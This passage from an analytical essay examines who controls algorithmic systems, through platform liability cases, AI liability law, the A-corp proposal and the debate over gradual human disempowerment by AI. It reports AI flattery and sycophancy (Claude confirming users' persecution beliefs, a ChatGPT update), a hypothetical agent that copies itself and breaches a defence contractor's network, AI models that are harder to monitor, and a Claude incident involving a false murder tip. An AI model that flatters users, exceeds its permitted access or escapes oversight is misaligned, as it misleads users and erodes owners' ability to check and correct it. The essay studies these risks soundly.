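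The first fine evidently did not make Foodinho understand its system. The fine may have been too small, or the people who could have fixed the platform may have worked for the parent company in Barcelona.

### Whose speech is a feed?

American courts have treated attribution as a question of free speech. The First Amendment protects a newspaper's choice of articles from government interference. If ranking a feed is a similar choice, the feed is the company's own speech. If the feed only passes on other people's posts, Section 230 should protect the company from lawsuits over them.

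In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that platforms such as Facebook and YouTube express themselves when they compile a feed according to their own content standards. The Court did not decide whether this also applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

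Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the opinion but imagined a case in which owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it simply to remove hateful content. She asked whether any human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if a language model then decides what is hateful. In a separate opinion, Justice Samuel Alito quoted a remark that even the people who build such models do not really understand their decisions, and asked whether those decisions are as expressive as human ones. X has begun using Grok for some of its post labelling, which brings practice closer to the case Barrett imagined.

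Two months after *Moody*, a federal appeals court used that decision's reasoning against a platform in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Nylah Anderson, who was ten, died after trying a "blackout challenge" from a video that TikTok had shown her on her "For You" page, and her mother sued. Section 230 protects companies only from liability for other people's content, so the court ruled that it does not cover TikTok's recommendations if a curated feed is the platform's own speech. The court suggested that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

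A different appeals court disagreed in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), holding that arranging users' posts with an algorithm is part of publishing them, so Section 230 still applies. The daughter of a pastor killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting had sued, arguing that Facebook helped to radicalise the murderer.

Under *Anderson*, a platform can say that its feed expresses its own judgment, which helps it against a law like Florida's but exposes it to lawsuits from people injured by what the feed recommends. If it says instead that the software merely follows users' behaviour, it weakens its claim to free speech. The company's lawyers have reasons to choose either position depending on the case, so neither is good evidence of what its engineers can control.

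### The youth-harm trials of 2026

Young people, school districts and states have sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap over harm to children. In the first case to reach a jury in Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 and awarded a young woman $6 million (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

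No second Los Angeles verdict followed. The next two young people whose cases were due for trial settled or dropped their claims. Jury selection for another trial began in late October, but Meta settled with both plaintiffs, who had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. The first school district chosen for trial also settled with all the companies.

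In August Meta agreed to pay far more, $17 billion, and add safety measures to settle the claims of 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Claims Journal puts the total for nearly every state and territory at up to $18 billion. The settlement does not establish that Meta did anything wrong, and the company may have agreed to it partly to avoid an unpredictable jury.

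New Mexico went to trial instead. New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes a two-phase case, with a jury trial on unfair practices from February to March and a trial before a judge in May on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. The jury found about 75,000 violations at the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, a total of $375 million. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. He compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution.

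Meta argued that Section 230 protected it, but the New Mexico Department of Justice avoided this defence by suing over how Meta designed its products, not over what users posted. Judge Biedscheid accepted the distinction. In another set of cases, a federal appeals court said in August that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not protect a company from being sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Judge Biedscheid also rejected the argument that teenagers' troubles have many causes. According to IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site*, he applied the old rule that people who cause harm must take their victims as they find them.

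A New Mexico judge's order limits Meta users under 18 in the state to 90 hours a month and requires better age checks, warnings and hidden like counts. It does not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations. According to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), the judge reasoned that other platforms have the same features, so restricting only Meta's would put it at a disadvantage. Tim Green's essay *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (2026) points to a one-sentence paragraph in which the judge refuses to issue any order on how Meta designs its algorithms.

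The judge found that the design was Meta's own conduct, and that competition was a reason not to make Meta alone change it. The second finding concerns fairness to one competitor. Supporters of the view that no one is in charge could cite it, but it does not show that Meta could not survive with a less compulsive feed. Meta said it would appeal, and the order set no deadline for the safety measures.

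New Mexico has since won a separate and much larger order. In October, a judge told Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta has said it will appeal that order too.

### Laws that rule out the excuse

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, covers lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used the system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including that the system did not cause the harm, that somebody else was partly to blame, or that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

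The last of these leaves part of Matthias's gap open. A company sued for negligence in California cannot use "the AI did it by itself" as a defense, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have expected the AI to do it. The same evidence will often support both arguments.

For the harms it covers, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and holds manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. If a defect is likely enough but excessively difficult for the claimant to prove for technical reasons, a court can presume it exists. Manufacturers can still escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict this defence.

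Member states must adopt the directive by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It allows claims for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. Lost income alone does not qualify, so a courier whose account an algorithm closes by mistake cannot use the directive to claim lost earnings. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, which might have helped people sue companies for carelessness.

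Couriers have to rely on the Platform Work Directive instead. It requires a human to make any decision to close an account, and it entitles workers to a written statement of the reasons. If they ask for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated their rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. The people who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the directive protects them from being dismissed or disciplined for doing so. The directive also helps workers show that they are employees.

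Only four of the 27 member states met the directive's deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, 2026). They appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries listed with Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three, and wrote that about half of the other countries were debating legislation (*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

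The delay matters because workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country turns it into national law. Most of the about 43 million people in the EU who work through apps still depend on older rules, such as the data protection law the Amsterdam drivers used, which applies directly.

### What liability shows about control

It is tempting to infer from these decisions that owners control their software, since courts keep making them pay for it. But different kinds of liability require different things:

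| Basis of liability | Who pays | Must they have been able to prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever failed to take reasonable care | Yes, with a reasonable precaution |
| Wrongs by employees at work | The employer | No |
| Harm by a dangerous animal | The keeper | No |
| Defective products | Mainly the manufacturer | Usually not |

An employer has to pay for a van driver's careless accident even if it trained the driver well and wasn't present. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the driving, can insure against accidents, and is best placed to reduce them. A zoo also has to pay if its tiger mauls a visitor, but that doesn't show that the zoo controlled the tiger. So a rule that always holds companies liable for their algorithms would be compatible with all three readings.

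A finding of negligence is stronger evidence that the owners had control. The Los Angeles jury had to consider what a reasonable company would have done, so its verdict implies that Meta and YouTube could have taken more care. The internal documents that lawyers used in these cases also support the claim that the owners had control. But the verdict is only one jury's judgment about one user, and both companies are appealing.

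Liability also changes what owners have reason to do. The hypothetical delivery firm whose three reviewers missed 243 wrongful closures a month could have hired nine more. Suppose each costs $4,000 a month and together they prevent 120 of those closures. The firm pays

9 × $4,000 ÷ 120 = $300

for each closure it prevents. If it cares only about money, it will hire them only when it expects a wrongful closure to cost it more than $300. If one wronged courier in ten makes a successful claim, the average award has to exceed $3,000. Few couriers would go to court for the sum that Moffatt won, which is why collective lawsuits and regulators' fines probably matter more.

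Negligence law can have a worse effect, because a company that studies its product and finds a problem creates evidence for people who later sue it. Its lawyers may therefore prefer that nobody look, which leaves the company with less effective control. Strict liability for defective products mostly avoids this, because a company has to pay whether or not it knew about the defect. Fines like those in Foodinho's case can also make it worthwhile for a company to find out what its software is doing, if they exceed the cost of investigating.

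### Giving AI agents a legal identity

Under all these rules, courts and regulators look for a person or company behind the software. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that this will not be enough once AI agents act for long periods with little supervision. They imagine someone who lets an AI assistant improve their home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Months later the FBI arrives because something in the group used a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others admits to authorising the use of that network.

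Arbel and colleagues distinguish *thin* identity, which links each action to a human who might have to answer for it, from *thick* identity, which picks out a lasting AI agent with coherent goals so that a penalty affects the agent that misbehaved. They think law needs both, because an AI might do harm that its owner could not reasonably have prevented, and punishing the owner would not deter such harm.

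Their solution is the "A-corp", a company owned by people and run by AI. It works roughly as follows:

1. The A-corp can own property, sign contracts and be sued. Its human owners must be identifiable.
2. The owner gives a digital certificate to an AI manager. Only actions that carry this certificate count legally as the A-corp's, and the manager can give other agents limited permissions.
3. The A-corp holds the money and computing power that the agents need for their goals, so the manager has a reason to share control only with agents whose goals match its own.
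4. A court can order the A-corp to pay damages. Agents that want to keep its resources therefore have a reason to take precautions, even if they care nothing about the law.

A-corps that trust the wrong agents should lose their money and disappear, leaving the better organised ones. This prediction applies to agents that plan ahead and respond to penalties, and it is somewhat optimistic, like any argument that competition will weed out bad companies. A badly run company can also do a great deal of damage before it goes bankrupt.

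In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. Critics objected that manufacturers could use such persons to avoid paying, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems should not have legal personality. Arbel and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin for the view opposed to electronic personhood, which is that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when machines cause harm.

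Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant developed the critics' objection in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017). They warned that artificial persons could shield the people behind them from liability while having too little money to compensate anyone. The A-corp would partly avoid this problem, since its owners could still be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. But an owner could put little money into an A-corp, collect its profits, and let it fail after an expensive accident. Compulsory insurance or a minimum amount of capital would reduce that risk.

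The A-corp proposal solves a problem that courts have rarely had with present platforms. The Garante could fine Foodinho without counting its algorithms, and New Mexico knew which company ran the feed it was suing over. An A-corp would also change the control it is meant to regulate, because the owner would give an AI manager the authority to sign contracts and spend money. Arbel and colleagues list gradual disempowerment among the objections they have to answer.

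## What each reading predicts about the future

A closed account or a fall in drivers' pay is compatible with all three readings, so current cases often don't show which one is right. The readings differ more clearly in what they predict will happen as software takes over more decisions.

### Five things to watch

| | If owners hold the power | If owners are losing control | If no one is in charge |
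|---|---|---|---|
| Faults that hurt owners | Owners fix them, and sooner than faults that hurt others | More and more go unfixed | Owners fix faults that put them behind rivals, but live with those that all rivals share |
| Gains from automation | Owners keep them | Owners keep less over time, as systems use up resources on things nobody wanted | Companies pass them on to customers or spend them on keeping up with rivals |
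| Rules aimed at owners | Outcomes change, even if a rule covers only one company | Companies accept the rules but can't make their systems follow them | Outcomes change only if a rule covers all rivals |
| Going back to human decisions | Affordable | Impossible or ruinous | Possible, but the company then loses out to rivals |
| Time needed to correct faults | Short, or shrinking as owners buy better monitoring | Growing | Short only where customers or investors punish delay |

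Zillow closed its home-buying business when it lost money, and Uber kept more money from each hour of drivers' work after it changed how it set their pay. Both facts support the owner-power reading. Rules have had mixed results. Glovo agreed to employ its Spanish couriers after large fines, but its Italian company, Foodinho, still couldn't explain part of its own data two years after its first fine.

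Foodinho could do without its facial-recognition checks for a while, though these were a small part of its system. Anthropic would find it much harder to go back to writing its software by hand. Its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Known correction times range from hours to about five months, but there are too few cases to tell whether they are getting longer or shorter.

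Faults that hurt owners are a more informative test than profits, because owners' indifference can't explain a long delay in fixing them. Returning to human decisions may be the best test, since each reading implies a different result and a company can try it for a day.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues expect that even the people at the top could eventually lose their influence. Their argument, slightly shortened, runs as follows:

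1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. It is also because these institutions can't function without human work and thought, so whoever runs them has to keep people reasonably well off.
2. AI that does most work better or more cheaply than people removes that need. Workers lose their wages and, with them, most of their influence as consumers. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to care what its citizens want.
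3. Companies and governments that insist on human decisions become slower and more expensive. Those that resist the change eventually lose their place to those that don't.
4. A loss in one area causes losses in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more of them.
5. Humanity therefore loses its influence bit by bit, and may be unable to get it back.

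Pay for work has made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most of what the economy produces is therefore made by people for people, which could change if wages disappeared.

If power shifts to AI, the result could be *relative* or *absolute disempowerment*. In the relative case, people may get richer while their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while the part that people direct falls from 90% to 20%. People now direct 200 instead of 90, but AI systems direct the other 800. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities.

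Institutions plausibly tend to serve people because they need them. Some governments that rely on oil revenue neglect their citizens. Norway's doesn't, probably because the country was already a democracy with strong institutions when it found oil. Laws and habits formed when institutions needed people can evidently outlast that need, though nobody knows for how long.

The no-one-in-charge reading, extended into the future, predicts that people who resist algorithmic control will lose their positions. Competition still leaves owners like Mark Zuckerberg a lot of room to refuse. The prediction would apply to them only if AI made rivals much more dangerous to dominant companies than they are now.

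### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence in this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he asks why the few who own the capital and run the leading countries and AI companies would lose theirs too.

He begins with income. If people no longer earn wages and AI systems earn none either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from an ever-growing number of other AI systems should push their pay down towards the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them almost nothing to save. If they still earned more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50%.

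If engineers have solved alignment, a president or chief executive can also get good advice by asking a truthful and very capable AI system where current policies are leading. They would presumably want to know if they were about to lose everything.

Finally, few people would have to coordinate. Davidson thinks that dozens of people control the leading governments and AI companies, and that they face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which lasting cooperation is possible. In the invented example of two apps, suppose both agree not to use the compulsive feed, and each will abandon the deal for good if the other breaks it. An app that breaks the deal earns $130 million instead of $100 million in the first month, but only $80 million in every later month. After three months it has earned $290 million, compared with $300 million if both had kept the deal.

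This works only if the other side notices the cheating quickly and a short lead isn't decisive. Both conditions are doubtful in a race to build more capable AI, where a company might hide its progress or turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one.

Some executives have at least said they want to cooperate. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported more coordination in September 2026, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, but other technology leaders objected to the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which would make cheating easier to spot. Amodei admitted that getting China to cooperate would be difficult. This is a weak test of Davidson's claim, because he was describing leaders who know they are about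 to lose power, and few of these executives seem to think they are.

Davidson guesses that total human disempowerment with alignment solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He had spent only a couple of days on the question and called his notes very rough, so the estimate deserves little weight. Still, his view is far from the loss-of-control reading, since he expects owners to lose their power mainly if their AI systems are misaligned.

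Davidson also made the best case he could for the other side, and found it more convincing than he had expected. People may prefer AI that flatters them and their political allies. Companies might then stop offering AI that is honest about the risks, because that honesty makes them look bad, until even their own executives have no truthful adviser. OpenAI's flattering update to ChatGPT in 2025 was a small example of this pressure, although the company withdrew it within days. Davidson still thought that a company's staff would have strong reasons to keep a truthful model for themselves.

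### Whether owning capital is enough

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) had already questioned the argument about income in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital in almost every society and controlled its politics. They should have been ideally placed to pay for the new factories and railways and profit from them, but within one or two centuries they had at most a minor role.

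Millidge gives five reasons why human owners might go the same way:

- **New kinds of capital.** Factories earned far more than farmland, and today's assets may likewise matter less than computing power or AI systems.
- **Gaps in what people can buy.** Most growth comes from new companies, and ordinary investors can't buy a share in every start-up even now.
- **Uncertainty.** Investors can't tell how much an unfamiliar business will earn, so they can't charge it the full value of their money. Some of the gain stays with whoever runs the business, which could be an AI system.
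- **Dilution.** In a fast-growing economy, even a small leak to newcomers adds up.
- **Weak control.** Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and the gap would widen if the managers were AI systems that worked faster and understood more.

The argument about dilution is easy to put into numbers. Suppose each round of growth is so large that earlier wealth hardly matters, and the existing owners capture 99% of the new wealth in proportion to their share. After *n* rounds, their share is

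0.99ⁿ

which falls to about half after 69 rounds. If they capture 90%, they drop below half after only seven. Millidge thinks that the real figure is probably under 50%.

But this calculation assumes that wealth leaks in only one direction. Suppose that in each round humans lose a fraction *a* of their share to AI systems and get back a fraction *b* of the AI systems' share, for instance through taxes. The human share then settles at

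b ÷ (a + b)

With a leak of 1% and a tax that returns 50%, people's share settles at about 98%. Even a large leak does limited damage if governments keep taxing AI systems and people keep control of those governments.

Jan Kulveit doubts they would. In a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that both property and taxation depend on the state, so more would depend on the state staying loyal to people. He also thinks people can keep power formally but lose it in practice. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer has any real say in how much it collects or how the government spends the money.

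Kulveit also asks whom a government's AI systems would obey. If they serve the state as an institution, politicians may come to approve whatever the systems recommend. If the systems obey the president personally, the country is moving toward dictatorship. Davidson replied by asking why officials in the first case wouldn't notice this and change the systems' goals. The answer probably depends on whether the officials could still judge the systems' advice.

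Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose power so quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he tried to rule against Parliament. Later kings gave way partly because they knew this history. If the analogy holds, an owner's loss of power to AI might look more like a violent takeover than a gradual change. But Millidge says that aristocrats in many countries lost their position peacefully.

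Readers also argued about the aristocrats in the comments on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the copy of Millidge's essay on the forum LessWrong. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and others replied that most noble families were no longer prominent. The heirs' wealth barely weakens Millidge's argument, because a rich duke with no say in government is a good example of relative disempowerment.

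A more serious objection in the same discussion is that if people's AI systems are competitive and fully aligned with them, owners can easily control their managers and know as much as anyone else. This would be like a large share of 19th-century industrialists and workers devoting themselves to making the aristocrats richer. It would remove most of the difficulties Millidge describes, so his case is much stronger for AI systems that are only roughly aligned or that act for themselves.

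The law matters too, since AI systems can't currently own property. Davidson sees no reason for competition to change that, because a person can use AI systems to make money and keep all of it. *Dos Capital* asks why anyone should assume that human ownership and control will last once AI does all the work. The law is one answer, but it protects owners only as long as somebody enforces it for them.

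Even if humans keep the capital, most of them may own very little. *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites the economist Thomas Piketty, who found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. Large investors can pay for better managers and have access to more kinds of investment. If nearly all income came from capital, this advantage would matter far more than it does today. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that replacing workers with AI would also entrench whoever is already powerful, because society would have less reason to care about everyone else. So if Davidson is right that owners can protect themselves, the likely result is an extreme version of what the owner-power reading describes.

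### Whether people would fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster almost without opposition. In their account, each loss of influence leads to further losses. Jedlička thinks losses would also provoke resistance, which could slow, reverse or redirect the process.

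He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and the rural workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Many workers who lose their jobs to AI are highly skilled, so they may organise better than the Luddites did. On the other side, people who work for AI companies or depend on them could become a powerful group of "AI-loyalists".

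Jedlička also expects countries to differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government tightly controls its companies and public debate. Early choices can also be hard to undo, as when a British law of 1846 set the track width for most new railway lines. Several different outcomes are therefore more likely than a single worldwide slide into disempowerment.

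His term *social singularity* means a sudden break in society caused by the expectation that very advanced AI will soon arrive. A serious conflict could therefore begin while owners still fully control their systems.

This is a good reason to think people would resist, but it is less clear that they would win. Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. Resistance would have to succeed while companies still needed people, or rely on votes and laws. If owners used AI to put down a revolt, the result would be power concentration.

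### Owners may gain first and lose control later

The owner-power and loss-of-control readings could both be right, at different times. At the hypothetical delivery firm that closes 10,000 accounts a month, for example, software at first saves the cost of dispatchers and reviewers, and profits rise. If the owners dislike the results, they can hire people again.

Ten years later, the former dispatchers have other jobs. The firm has expanded into cities where no human has ever assigned an order. One AI agent rewrites the closure rules every week, and another reports to the owners on how well the rules are working. Profits might be high, and the owners could still ask somebody to investigate 200 random closures, but the investigator would have to rely on records the agents had produced.

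For owners to lose effective control in this way, four things have to be true:

- They rely on software for important decisions that nobody can check in time.
- The people who could take over have left or forgotten how, and no independent system can replace the software.
- The company can't bear the cost of stopping it.
- The software does things that the owners don't want.

If the last condition isn't met, the owners are dependent but haven't yet lost anything they care about, like passengers with a good pilot. They would find out how dependent they were only when something went wrong.

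The loss would also have to be permanent to count as the disaster that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing over decisions would permanently disempower people only if every realistic way to regain control failed. People may still have the right to decide, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

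Current evidence is strongest for the difficulty of checking AI. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most capable AI models are becoming harder to monitor. Experiments have also found that human reviewers check AI's work less well than companies tend to assume.

There is also some evidence of dependence. According to The Straits Times, Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and speeds up the development of the next Claude model. Anthropic still employs engineers who could read the code and write more of it, so it could return to human programming, but it would probably fall behind its rivals if it did so alone. At this stage, that situation fits the no-one-in-charge reading better than the loss-of-control reading.

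*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how governments might lose the necessary expertise. Visible crises take up money and staff, so the experts who could foresee slower problems leave. Officials then hand more decisions to AI and become even less able to question them. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if governments add safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. These figures depend on untested assumptions, so they aren't forecasts. The mechanism is still believable, because organisations do lose skills they stop using.

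No company is known to have found that it would lose too much by switching off a harmful system. After the false murder tip, Anthropic cut off Claude's internet access in all its internal testing and carried on.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Research on chatbots gives some idea of how software might come to do things that people wouldn't want on reflection. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude using privacy-preserving software. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

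Researchers looked for conversations with Claude that could leave people with false beliefs, lead them to adopt moral judgments that weren't really theirs, or get them to act against their own values. For example, some users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, apparently sent its answer word for word, and came straight back for the next message. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In other conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that somebody was persecuting them.

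Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But even at a rate of one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 such cases daily. Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes from conversations that users chose to give feedback on, and it may only reflect a change in which users gave feedback.

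Users gave a thumbs-up to the worrying conversations more often than to others. OpenAI thinks training on such ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter people, and it could make this problem worse too. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer.

The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what people did after the conversation. It also covered users, not owners, and it shows that a company can look for and find a subtle problem in its product. But executives use chatbots too, and if they come to prefer advisers that agree with them, they may ignore Davidson's truthful advisers.

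Sharma and colleagues suggest that competition could spread this through the economy. Before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If the teams are more productive but their members stop applying their own judgment, a growing amount of important work will reflect values that nobody in particular holds.

### The positions of November 2026

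Some researchers think all of this would take much longer than people at AI companies expect. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI could transform society as electricity did, without becoming something like a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will limit how fast society changes.

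In one example from Kapoor and colleagues, AI may speed up drug discovery, but each drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. They want to reform such institutions when the rules hold back real benefits, but they also value the stability these institutions provide. They add that AI performs much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. In their test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

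If they are right, owners and governments will have time to notice growing dependence and respond. But institutions don't slow every change equally. A new drug needs a regulator's approval, while a technology company can automate its own programming without asking anyone. The owners of AI companies may therefore be the most likely to become dependent early, though Davidson expects them to stay in control longest.

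In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that those owners disagreed publicly about whether humans should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI. Some people at Anthropic apparently thought that AI might eventually take over certain decisions. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, and Sam Altman warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

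Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

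The executives' public statements differ less than their quarrel suggests, since none of them says that machines should rule. They all run companies that sell AI to take over work and decisions, so their intentions are a poor guide to how much control people will keep. Amodei did raise one practical limit, warning that companies might need to restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. This is where owners could first lose the ability to check their own products.

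Castro notes that Amodei's reply separates the question of whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more of people's work. The distinction is hard to maintain on a delivery platform. To the company, closing a courier's account is a routine task, but to the courier who loses an income, the software is exercising authority.

Some people would welcome a handover to AI. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to let well-aligned AI make important decisions, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. One of Millidge's readers argued that a peaceful loss of human power needn't be bad if AI systems deserve a share in the future, as children do. But even if a handover were wise, someone would have to decide to make it. If a few executives or presidents decided for everyone, most people would have lost power to them before any AI system received it.
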